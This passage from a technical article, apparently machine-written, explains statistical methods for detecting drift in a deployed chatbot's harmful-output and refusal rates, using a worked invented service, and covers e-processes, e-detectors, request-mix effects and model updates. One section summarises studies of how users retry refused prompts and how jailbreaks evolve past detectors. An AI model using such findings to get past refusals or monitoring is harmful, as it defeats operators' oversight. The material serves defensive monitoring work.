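This threshold is far too high for rare events. With $\delta=0.002$ and four weeks of the invented service's turns on each side of the split, $\varepsilon$ is 863 per 100,000, while the harmful-output rate is only 20 per 100,000. A tighter version uses the variance of the data in the window, but the rate would still have to rise by about 44 per 100,000, so even a tripling would probably go undetected.

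### Betting against the baseline

An e-process measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the rate is above the baseline. The gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each turn, the operator chooses a bet size $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/p_0$, using only earlier turns. After $t$ turns the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(Z_i-p_0)\bigr).$$

A harmful turn increases the wealth and a harmless one reduces it slightly. If the chance of harm is never above $p_0$, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha=5\%$.

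Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the rate doesn't rise above $p_0$, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 and otherwise plays on. The expected wealth can't exceed the initial 1, but if the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would push it above $0.05\times20=1$. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every turn and stop at any time without correcting for the number of checks.

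How fast does the wealth grow when the rate is $q$? The best constant bet is $\lambda=(q-p_0)/(p_0(1-p_0))$. It gives an average growth in the logarithm of wealth, per turn, of

$$\operatorname{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=q\ln\frac{q}{p_0}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}.$$

For a doubling from 20 to 40 per 100,000, the best bet is almost exactly 1, so each harmful turn doubles the wealth. The growth is 0.0000773 per turn, and reaching 20 takes roughly

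$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.0000773}\approx 39{,}000 \text{ turns},$$

or about four days at the invented service. (The true average is nearer 42,000, because the last harmful turn usually carries the wealth past 20.) These figures assume that the turns are independent, the judge is perfect, the operator knows both rates, and the rate has already doubled when the betting starts.

Relaxing the last three conditions slows detection considerably. If the operator monitors the hypothetical judge's flags instead, the flagged rate rises only from 116 to 132 per 100,000, and detection takes about four weeks. If people read every flag and the operator counts only confirmed harm, detection takes about five days.

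The baseline is also an estimate. If it comes from 28 days with 56 harmful turns in total, the true baseline rate could plausibly be as high as 26 per 100,000. Testing against 26, and splitting the 5% equally between errors in the baseline and in the new data, increases the wait to about 11 days.

A bet aimed at the wrong rate can delay the alarm or even lose money. If the true rate is 30 per 100,000, betting as if it were 40 takes about 38 days to bring the wealth to 20, compared with 14 for the best bet. If the true rate is below 29, the wealth from that same bet tends to shrink, even though harm has increased by up to 44%. The operator can split the initial money among several bet sizes and add up the results. With four sizes, including the best one, detecting a doubling of the harm rate takes at most about 57,000 turns, so splitting the money adds fairly little delay.

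### Restarting the bet

A betting test that has been losing for weeks must recover its losses before it can raise an alarm. At the invented service, after 28 ordinary days of betting that the rate has doubled, the test's wealth is typically about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of a unit. If the rate then doubles, the alarm takes about 26 days instead of four.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler at every step. An e-detector is a measure of evidence whose expected value, whenever the operator stops, is no more than the expected time elapsed. Let $L_n$ be the factor by which a gambler's wealth changes on day $n$. There are two simple versions, both starting from zero:

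$$D^{\text{SR}}_n=L_n\,(D^{\text{SR}}_{n-1}+1), \qquad D^{\text{CU}}_n=L_n\max\{D^{\text{CU}}_{n-1},1\}.$$

The SR version, named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, adds up the wealth of all the gamblers. The CU version uses only the wealth of the richest gambler, and the logarithm of that wealth is essentially a CUSUM score.

Raising an alarm when either version reaches $A$ gives an average run length of at least $A$ steps. This is because the detector's value at the alarm is at least $A$, and its expected value there can't exceed the expected time of the alarm. With daily updates and a threshold of 365, the invented service would run for at least a year, on average, before a false alarm. The SR version would detect a doubling in about a week, no matter how long it had been running.

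The guarantee holds for any pre-change process that meets the condition on $L_n$, but it can make detection much slower. If the operator updates the CU version after every turn, a year is 3.65 million steps and the guaranteed threshold is also 3.65 million. Detecting a doubling then takes about 19 days. For independent turns at exactly 20 per 100,000, a threshold of 183 would give an average run length of a year and a delay of about six days. When the operator doesn't know the pre-change process well enough to calculate such a threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend the SR version, which is never slower than the CU version at the same threshold.

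The Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. Applied to the points difference in each game, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the SR version detected the improvement in March 2015 and the CU version in February 2016. In simulations with independent yes-or-no outcomes, the SR version often had a shorter delay than a CUSUM given the exact new rate. This doesn't contradict the optimality of CUSUM, which concerns the worst case.

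According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors appear to be the first change detectors with a proven average run length for many problems where the form of the distribution is unknown.

### Do these methods need independence?

Shin and colleagues do not assume independent observations, and it would be easy to conclude that the dependence described in the previous section no longer matters. The condition they need is

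$$P(Z_t=1\mid \text{everything observed before } t)\le p_0 \quad\text{for every } t.$$

The chance of a harmful turn may vary from turn to turn and depend on the past, as long as it never exceeds $p_0$. Independent turns with a constant rate of $p_0$ meet this condition, but clustered turns with an average rate of $p_0$ do not, because one harmful turn from a determined user raises the chance of another above $p_0$.

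In the earlier example, one user's requests raised the day's count of harmful turns from about 2 to 7. With $\lambda=1$, such a day multiplies the wealth by about 17, and two in a row multiply it by about 300. An alarm raised by this burst is mathematically correct, because the chance of harm given the past was above $p_0$ at the time. But if the user then leaves and the rate returns to normal, it is a false alarm for an operator who wanted to detect drift.

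The operator can allow for clustering within a day by replacing $Z$ with the day's harmful-output rate and betting once a day. The condition is then that the expected rate, given all previous days, is at most $p_0$, however much harmful turns cluster within a day. The best daily bet takes about six days to detect a doubling instead of four, and a day with 7 harmful turns multiplies the wealth by only about 3.4. A burst that lasts several days still violates the condition from its second day onwards.

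Another remedy is to raise $p_0$ until ordinary fluctuations stay below it. In the previous section, shocks moved the invented service's refusal rate around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so a $p_0$ of 2.5% would exceed the refusal rate on more than 99% of days. However, detecting a lasting rise to 2.65% would then take nearly a week, compared with about a third of a day when $p_0$ is 2%. This remedy also replaces the assumption of independence with an assumption about the highest rate that can occur without drift, which has to be estimated from past data.

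### Monitors built for deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to ignore changes in the data that don't make a model's performance worse. It compares two bounds:

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the model's expected loss, such as its error rate.
2. After each new labelled result, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the loss since deployment.
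3. Raise an alarm if $L_t>U+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest increase the operator is willing to accept.

The lower bounds come from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that together all contain the true value with a stated probability. If $U$ has an error probability of $\delta_S$ and the confidence sequence has one of $\delta_T$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. The loss must have a known minimum and maximum, as it always does with yes-or-no labels.

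In tests on images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, clean images raised no alarm. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down was the only distortion tested that consistently raised one, though it is arguably the one people notice least. On a second set of images, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

Bounds that adapt to the variance detected harm sooner in the paper's simulations, and they are essential for rare events. Hoeffding's bound, a standard one that ignores the variance, would add a margin of 257 per 100,000 to the invented service's baseline of 20 per 100,000, even with 28 days of data.

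The method also works when the distribution keeps changing, provided the observations are still independent, but it then tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which changes slowly. If the invented service has had 100 days at 20 harmful turns per 100,000 and the rate then doubles, the average takes another 100 days to reach 30. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a change detector to the same problem, using intervals that run backwards from the present. On average, the detector finds larger increases in loss sooner.

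Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current loss instead of its running average. They use the betting formula above with a maximum acceptable loss $\epsilon$ in place of $p_0$, and they do not require independent samples. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, never exceeds $\epsilon$, so bursts cause the difficulty already described. Each bet depends on the average $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of earlier losses:

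$$\lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\;\min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu-\epsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\epsilon)^2},\;\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\right\}\right\}.$$

The gambler bets nothing while the average loss is below $\epsilon$, which prevents much of the decline in wealth during quiet periods. The formula approximates the best bet but gives bets that are too small for rare events. When the rate doubles from 20 to 40 per 100,000, it gives a bet of 0.5 instead of 1, even if $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are exactly right, and the wait for an alarm grows from 39,000 turns to 48,000.

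The experiments covered image classifiers facing a growing share of unfamiliar pictures, satellite images taken over several years, and the gradual wear of a ship's turbine. With $\epsilon$ and the false-alarm limit both at 10%, comparing the running average loss with $\epsilon$ gave too many false alarms. The betting method stayed within the limit and detected violations sooner than the other methods that did, though later than the running average.

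Timans and colleagues also recommend using only recent observations to reduce the delay, but warn that this can increase false alarms. If the operator multiplies only the factors in a sliding window, a new gambler effectively starts betting at every step. Ville's inequality limits each gambler's chance of ever causing a false alarm, but not the chance that at least one of them does.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to cases where human labels are scarce. At every step, it uses the prediction-powered estimate described earlier to combine a few trusted labels with many from a labelling model, then calculates the two bounds as before. The guarantee holds even if the labelling model is poor, and the weight given to that model's labels can change over time as long as it depends only on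 past data.

One experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one trusted label and 15 unlabelled questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average loss passed the limit at step 280. The new method, which also uses labels from another model, raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for trusted labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

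The gain is modest, the delay is long, and the 25% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is lenient. The gain could disappear for harmful outputs as rare as the invented service's, since machine labels hardly improved the estimate of the daily rate in the earlier calculations. The paper calls its guarantee "assumption-free", but its setup draws independent samples at each step. More accurately, the method assumes nothing about how the distribution changes over time.

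### Many metrics and many groups of users

A company usually tracks many rates. If the invented service tracked 20 kinds of harm in each of 10 user groups, it would have 200 series. Even if each series had an average run length of one year, there would be a false alarm about every two days across all of them. Splitting the sample also slows detection. A group with a tenth of the turns needs ten times as many days, so the four-day example would take about 39 days.

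The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. It is a better target here than the chance of any false alarm, because a team can tolerate one false alarm in ten. For tests made once, the usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the $K$ p-values (each the chance of a result at least this extreme without drift) from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/K$, and raises alarms for the first $k$. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most $q$. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) extends the idea to several streams of data that arrive over time.

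With e-processes, the corresponding rule finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th greatest wealth is at least $K/(kq)$, then raises alarms for the $k$ series with the greatest wealth. Suppose 20 kinds of harm at the invented service each have a baseline of 20 per 100,000, and $q$ is 10%. If only one of them doubles, its wealth must reach 200, which takes about seven days. If five double together, each needs to reach only 40, which takes about five days. The rule doesn't require the series to be independent, which is useful because one jailbreak can raise several of these rates at once.

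E-processes still become slow to detect changes after a long quiet period. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, notes that strict false-discovery control in general has the same problem, because the threshold may already be very high by the time a late change happens.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that an operator who may choose when to stop cannot have both a finite average run length and a low false discovery rate. Suppose nothing ever drifts. A detector with a finite average run length will still eventually raise an alarm, and if the operator waits for that alarm and then reports it, every discovery in the report is false. A longer average run length delays this false report but does not prevent it.

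Their alternative, error over patience, is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. If this ratio is at most $\alpha$, the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha B$ for any stopping rule that takes $B$ days or fewer on average. An operator who wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% over an expected 90 days sets $\alpha$ to 1/900 per day. If no series drifts, this also guarantees an average run length of at least 900 days until the first alarm in any series.

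To achieve this, they apply the rule for e-processes to e-detectors, with $\alpha$ in place of $q$. With 20 series at the invented service, a single drifting series needs an e-detector value of 18,000 to be flagged, and detecting a doubling takes about 12 days. In their simulations with fixed change times, this method reported more true changes, and sooner, than a version of CUSUM adjusted for the length of monitoring. Methods that only have to detect that at least one series has changed can be faster still, because they can pool weak evidence from many series without identifying which ones changed.

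The series may depend on one another here too, but each e-detector must remain valid given the history of all of them. If bursts of violent content tend to come a day before bursts of hateful content, the chance of hateful content can exceed its baseline the day after a burst of violent content, even if the history of hateful content alone doesn't predict the increase. A monitor that is valid for each metric on its own may then raise too many false alarms when the operator watches the metrics together.

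## When users change and adapt

Assuming stationarity means assuming that users, as well as the model, don't change. In a real service, this assumption fails in at least three ways. Requests vary with the calendar, the request mix changes as people start and stop using the service, and users change what they ask because of how the model responds. Any of these can change the refusal rate even if the model stays the same, and changes in what users ask can also hide a large change in the model. Unlike the short-lived shocks discussed earlier, these changes recur or persist, so an operator can't treat them as noise.

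### Weekdays and seasons

Suppose the invented service gets two kinds of requests, ordinary and sensitive. The model refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of sensitive ones. If sensitive requests make up 5.8% of turns on weekdays and 3% at weekends, they average 5% over the week, and the average refusal rate is 1.95%. The rate is 2.10% on weekdays and 1.57% at weekends. Every Saturday, the sample contains about 38 fewer refusals than average, a difference of nearly three standard deviations.

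Weekly totals remove this pattern, as described earlier. An operator who wants to keep the daily series can add seasonal terms to the logistic regression instead:

$$\ln\frac{R_t}{1-R_t} = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma_{d(t)} + A\sin\frac{2\pi t}{365.25} + B\cos\frac{2\pi t}{365.25}.$$

Here $\gamma_{d(t)}$ is the effect of the day of the week, with Monday's set to zero, and $A$ and $B$ determine the size and timing of an annual wave. The trend $\beta$ is the change that remains after allowing for the weekly and annual cycles.

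Weekday terms work well for refusals but poorly for harmful outputs. Four Mondays at the invented service contain about 8 harmful turns, so the estimate of Monday's rate has a relative standard error of 35%.

The annual wave is harder to estimate. If the refusal rate swings by 0.2 percentage points either side of its yearly average, the 28-day slope test raises an alarm in about 18% of windows, instead of 5%, when the rate is changing fastest. The operator needs several years of data to remove the wave. In a single year, the wave overlaps so much with a straight trend that fitting both increases the trend's standard error by about 60%. One year of data also can't show whether a rise in December will recur. School terms and some holidays move from year to year, and they begin too abruptly for a smooth wave to fit.

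Seasonal terms also work only if the cycle stays the same. If students replace office workers as the main users, last year's weekday terms will give the wrong corrections.

### An alarm without a change, and a change without an alarm

With 95% ordinary and 5% sensitive requests, the refusal rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%.$$

If the sensitive share rises to 7%, it becomes

$$0.93 \times 1\% + 0.07 \times 20\% = 2.33\%.$$

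The daily sample then contains about 233 refusals instead of 195. That is almost three standard deviations above the baseline and enough to trigger an alarm on most days, although the model responds to every request as before.

The reverse case is worse. Suppose an update doubles the refusal rate for sensitive requests to 40%, and half of the people who send them stop asking. If ordinary requests take their place, the total is

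$$0.975 \times 1\% + 0.025 \times 40\% = 1.98\%.$$

(If nothing replaces the lost requests, the overall refusal rate is 2.00%.) Even with an exactly known baseline, the operator would need about 240 days of data to detect such a small rise with 80% power. Counting refused sensitive turns doesn't help either, because the sample contains 100 a day both before and after the update. The operator has to divide that count by the number of sensitive turns, which has fallen from 500 to 250 a day. The refusal rate among sensitive turns rises from 20% to 40%, or about eight standard deviations, so one day of data is enough to detect it.

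The mix of requests can change within months. Hicke and Tomlinson classified conversations with Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The main cause was the arrival of new users with different habits, and changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individual users. The study excluded everyone who had used Copilot in the preceding three months, so it probably overstates how quickly the mix changes at a mature service. Its findings are still a reason to record when each account first appeared and to compare rates among older and newer accounts.

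### Separating the mix from the model

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates within groups. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of such methods, gives the formula. In the notation used earlier, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the present, it is

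$$R_1-R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{k,1}-w_{k,0})\,\frac{r_{k,1}+r_{k,0}}{2}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (r_{k,1}-r_{k,0})\,\frac{w_{k,1}+w_{k,0}}{2}}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

The formula multiplies the change in each group's share by the group's average refusal rate, and the change in each group's refusal rate by its average share. The two parts add up to the total change.

An operator can also reweight the current rates to the baseline mix:

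$$R_t^{\text{fixed}} = \sum_k w_{k,0}\,r_{k,t}.$$

This estimates what today's refusal rate would be if the mix of requests were the same as in the baseline period, much as a consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The table applies both methods to the two examples.

| | Baseline | More sensitive requests | Stricter model, half the sensitive requests gone |
|---|---|---|---|
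| Sensitive share | 5% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Refusal rate for sensitive requests | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Overall refusal rate | 1.95% | 2.33% | 1.975% |
| Change due to mix (points) | | +0.38 | −0.725 |
| Change within groups (points) | | 0 | +0.75 |
| Refusal rate at the baseline mix | 1.95% | 1.95% | 2.95% |

In the hidden case, the reweighted rate jumps by one percentage point. Its daily standard error is larger than the ordinary rate's (about 0.18 points, compared with 0.14), but the jump is still easy to see.

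The reweighted rate rises by 1 point but Kitagawa's within-group part is only 0.75, because Kitagawa's formula assigns half of the interaction between the within-group and mix changes to each part. A three-part version of the formula, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses to study jobs' exposure to AI, reports the interaction separately. For the hidden case, it gives +1 point within groups, −0.475 from the mix and −0.5 from the interaction.

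Neither version accounts for the order of events. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, by Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, applies the same idea to continuous change. An operator can approximate this by decomposing each day's change and adding up the results. If the model becomes stricter first and users leave afterwards, the within-group changes add up to +1 point and the changes in mix add up to −0.975 points. This describes what happened better, but the daily parts are noisy, and the operator needs enough turns in each group to estimate them.

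### Where the separation fails

Reweighting can greatly increase the noise from rare groups. In the earlier three-way split, requests for disallowed content made up 1% of the invented service's traffic, or about 100 sampled turns a day. If they fell to 0.1%, the sample would contain about 10, but reweighting would still count the group as 1% of traffic. One harmful turn among those 10 would then add 100 per 100,000 to that day's reweighted harmful-output rate, which is five times the normal total rate. If the group vanished, the reweighted rate would be undefined.

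A group can also be too broad. Suppose 80% of sensitive requests are medical, with a refusal rate of 10%, and the other 20% concern weapons, with a refusal rate of 60%. The rate for the whole group is 20%. If the weapons share rises to 30%, the group's rate rises to 25%, and the rise counts as a change within groups under Kitagawa's formula. The operator would suspect the model, although only the mix inside the group has changed. Finer groups reduce this error but each contain fewer turns.

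New kinds of request have no baseline. Suppose a new feature attracts requests that grow to 3% of traffic, and the model refuses 15% of them. The overall refusal rate rises to 2.34%, but the reweighted rate stays at 1.95% because the new kind was absent from the baseline. If the classifier labels these requests ordinary instead, the refusal rate for ordinary requests appears to rise from 1% to 1.44%.

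An operator can look for unfamiliar requests without defining categories in advance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared the content and style of 1,000-prompt samples from different parts of WildChat, the public log described earlier. On MAUVE, one of their measures, lower scores mean greater differences. Samples from different times scored 0.54 on average, and samples from different places scored 0.05. An operator can use such a score as a sign that the categories may be out of date, but it doesn't show which requests are new or whether they should change the refusal rate. The operator still has to read some of the requests, revise the categories and relabel the baseline.

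The classifier that assigns the groups can drift too. Suppose it once recognised every sensitive request but now labels one in five as ordinary. Sensitive requests appear to fall from 5% to 4% of traffic, and the refusal rate for requests labelled ordinary rises from 1% to 1.2%. Kitagawa's formula then gives a mix effect of −0.19 points and a within-group effect of +0.19 points, although neither the users nor the model has changed. The frozen check set and fresh human labels described earlier for the judge also work for this classifier.

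The formula also can't show why the mix changed. In the hidden case, it attributes −0.725 points to the mix, which sounds like something users did on their own, but they left because the model had become stricter. When estimating the effect of a treatment, an analyst may hold constant the treatment's causes but not its consequences. The 2015 history traces this rule to a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. Here the treatment is the update, and one of its consequences is that users left. The reweighted rate correctly shows that the model treats sensitive requests more strictly, but it doesn't measure the full effect of the update, which includes the requests that people no longer make.

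### When the model changes its own traffic

Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this problem in general terms in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a data distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$, whereas in ordinary machine learning the distribution doesn't depend on the model. A bank that lends to people with many credit lines, for example, gives applicants a reason to open more of them.

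A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. A company that retrains on these data has no reason to change the model. A stable model may not be the best possible one, because another model might perform better on the data that its own deployment would produce.

For a chat service, both parts of the refusal rate depend on the model:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_k w_k(\theta)\,r_k(\theta).$$

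Suppose that every doubling of the refusal rate for sensitive requests halves their share of traffic, as it did in the hidden case. Refused sensitive requests then always make up 1% of traffic, and the overall refusal rate stays below 2%. Even if the model refused every sensitive request, their share would fall to 1% and the overall rate would be 1.99%. An operator watching only the overall rate would miss a complete refusal to help with medicine or law. Users' reactions are unlikely to offset a change so exactly, but a partial reaction still makes the change harder to see.

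Each model needs its own monitoring baseline because an update can change what people ask. When that happens, the old baseline no longer describes current traffic, even if the refusal rate has stayed the same.

Users also take time to react. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, use a version of the theory in which today's distribution depends on yesterday's as well as on the model:

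$$\rho_t = \mathcal D(\theta_t,\rho_{t-1}).$$

If the company keeps the same model in place, the distribution eventually settles under certain mathematical conditions. Suppose half of the invented service's sensitive requests disappear after the update, as before, but each day only a tenth of those still due to disappear do so. The expected refusal rate over the following four weeks is then:

| Days since the update | Sensitive share | Overall refusal rate |
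|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.95% |
| 7 | 3.7% | 2.44% |
| 14 | 3.1% | 2.20% |
| 28 | 2.6% | 2.03% |

On the chart, this looks like a burst that is fading. After four weeks, the slope test would show a steep fall in refusals, although the model is still twice as strict with sensitive requests as before the update. An operator who took the first 14 days as the new baseline would set it at about 2.5% and later see an apparent improvement of half a percentage point.

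It is therefore better to wait until the request shares have stopped moving before fixing a baseline. In this example that takes about a month, during which the operator can compare the rates within groups. Some services may update their models too often for the shares to settle. The theory also assumes that the final distribution doesn't depend on the starting point, which is doubtful if people who leave after a bad experience never return.

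### Adding changes from outside

Waiting isn't enough if other things are also changing. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine users' reactions with changes that would have happened anyway:

$$\mathcal D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t.$$

$P_t$ is the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, and $\alpha_t$ is its weight. If $\alpha_t$ is zero, the data depends entirely on how users react to the model, and if it is one, the model has no influence on the data. $P_t$ can change from day to day, which can change the performatively stable model too, so there may never be a permanent baseline.

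Lee and Zrnic ask whether a company can keep up by repeatedly retraining on its latest data. They show that each round multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most

$$\frac{(1-\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon\,\beta}{\mu}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, $\beta$ how strongly a change in the data affects training, and $\mu$ how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. If the fraction is below one, each round brings the model closer to its target. A large share of data that don't react to the model therefore helps if $P_t$ changes slowly. If $P_t$ changes quickly, the target moves away between rounds.

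The experiment used data on 30,000 credit-card customers and simulated people who altered their applications to get better scores. Giving the outside part more weight made retraining work better when that part stayed fixed, and worse when it jumped at random. The mathematical result requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't have, and no real people reacted to a model in the experiment. The work is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as a prediction about chat services.

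An operator can observe only the combined distribution in the logs. If the sensitive share falls from 5% to 4% after an update, some users may have reacted to the update, or the school holidays may have begun. Different values of $\alpha_t$, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ and $P_t$ can produce the same traffic, and a longer series of logs can't separate them without further assumptions.

### How users and attackers adapt

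Some users react to a refusal within minutes. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests in WildChat and linked those that appeared to be versions of one another. The chatbots refused about 23% of sensitive requests (sexually explicit or similar) and 1.9% of the others. Sensitive requests that followed a refusal were exact or nearly exact repeats 17% of the time, compared with 8% for those that followed an answer. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats got past the refusal.

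Among users who repeated a request both in the same conversation and in a new one, 7% of repeats succeeded in the same conversation and 28% in a new one. Overall, 94.2% of the revised prompts came from a different conversation than the previous version, so an operator who looks for retries only within single conversations will miss most of them.

Retries alone can create drift. Suppose users of the invented service resend 17% of refused requests and the model refuses 64% of these repeats. If users learn that trying again often works and start resending 34%, daily refusals rise from 200 to about 227, with no change in how the model treats any message. Because the model refuses repeats far more often than first attempts, a split by topic would show the increase within groups and make it look as if the model had changed. Treating repeats as a separate group would avoid this error.

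Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83.1% of the linked groups with a jailbreak, the earliest prompt contained one, which suggests that most people who use jailbreaks do so from the start and not in response to a refusal. But the method linked prompts by the wording of their first 300 tokens (words or parts of words). Pasting a long jailbreak in front of a refused request would have changed that wording and might have started a new group, so the true share of jailbreaks that follow a refusal could be higher.

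Studies that cover longer periods are older. The best-known early one is *Do Anything Now*, by Xinyue Shen and colleagues, which used prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The study identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). People in such communities can copy and revise one another's prompts.

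In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a detector keeps working as jailbreaks change. They trained it on the first month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels, without new human ones, reduced the missed share from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

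These data are partly synthetic. For most of the jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues drew ten a day from a website's list of 76, choosing popular or fast-rising ones more often. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The results therefore show how a detector's performance declines as jailbreaks go in and out of fashion, but provide little evidence of how attackers would respond to the detector. Determined attackers who could test their prompts against it would probably make its performance decline faster.

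The number of jailbreaks also depends on how a jailbreak is defined. Piet and colleagues reused the collection from *Do Anything Now* and removed 1,036 of its 2,674 distinct prompts because they were role-play scenarios written for a single purpose.

Copilot users' stable habits don't rule out adaptation to refusals, because Hicke and Tomlinson's categories were too broad to show whether someone had reworded a refused request. Most users may change very little while a small group adapts quickly, and that group may account for many of the harmful outputs.

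No published study appears to follow the same attackers before and after a known change to a deployed model's safeguards. Such a study would provide the most direct evidence of how fast attackers adapt. Companies could collect this evidence from their own account records.

### What only an experiment can show

An experiment can show what would have happened without an update, which logs from a single version of a service can't. Lee and Zrnic suggest splitting the population in half and deploying a different model to each half. A company could instead keep a small random group of users on the old version. Suppose the sensitive share was 5% in both groups before the update, and a month later it is 4% with the old model and 2.5% with the new one. Outside changes then account for a fall of about 1 percentage point, and the update for another 1.5.

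To measure how users react to a new model, the company has to randomly assign whole accounts to either the old model or the new one, because a user who switches between them from message to message will react to both. The experiment also has to run long enough for people to react. When it ends, the company should count requests and refusals for every account it assigned, including accounts that have stopped sending requests. Comparing only the refusal rates of the remaining requests would leave out the people who stopped asking.

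Even a random split misses reactions that spread from one group to the other. If users of the new version complain on social media that the assistant no longer answers medical questions, users of the old version may stop asking them too, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of the update. Attackers can also share a new jailbreak across the two groups.

The experiment can show that the update made sensitive requests disappear, but not what users did instead. They may have given up, moved to another service, or learned to word the same requests so that the classifier labels them ordinary. In the last case, the risk would remain. To check for this, reviewers can read a sample of requests labeled ordinary from accounts that used to send sensitive ones.

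## When the model is updated repeatedly

An update can change a monitored rate overnight, and the slope test turns such a step into an exaggerated gradual rise, as shown earlier. If the rate jumps by $\Delta$ and $m$ of the window's $n$ days fall after the jump, the fitted line rises across the window by

$$\frac{6m(n-m)}{n(n+1)}\,\Delta.$$

When a jump falls in the middle of a 28-day window, the fitted line changes across the window by 1.45 times the size of the jump. The line overstates the jump from about one week to about three weeks after the update.

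Several small steps look even more like a trend. Suppose the invented service gets an update at the end of each of the first three weeks in the window, and each update adds 0.05 percentage points to the refusal rate. The fitted line rises by 0.18 points, and the steps are never more than 0.025 points away from it. Daily noise is 0.14 points, so nobody could tell from the chart that the rise came in steps.

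### A level and a slope for every update

If the operator knows the dates of the updates, it can put them into the regression. *Segmented regression* gives each period between updates its own straight line:

$$R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl[\gamma_j\,U_{j,t} + \delta_j\,(t-T_j)\,U_{j,t}\bigr] + \text{error}.$$

Here $T_j$ is the first day of update $j$, and $U_{j,t}$ is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ is the jump, and $\delta_j$ is the change in slope. Medical researchers use this model to study the effect of a new policy or treatment. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* applies it to pupils' learning losses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper gives the version for two interventions and notes that estimating each slope requires at least two measurements.

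Two measurements make a slope possible to calculate, but not accurate. If the periods before and after an update each last $m$ days and the daily errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the estimated jump is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\gamma) = \sigma^2\,\frac{8m^2+4}{m(m^2-1)} \approx \frac{8\sigma^2}{m}.$$

The difference between two plain averages has a variance of only $2\sigma^2/m$. Fitting the slopes roughly doubles the standard error because the operator has to extend both lines to the day of the update, where the fitted values are least precise. The table shows the changes in refusal rate that the invented service could detect with 80% power.

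| Days between updates | Smallest jump, levels and slopes fitted (points) | Smallest jump, levels only (points) | Smallest change in slope (points a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

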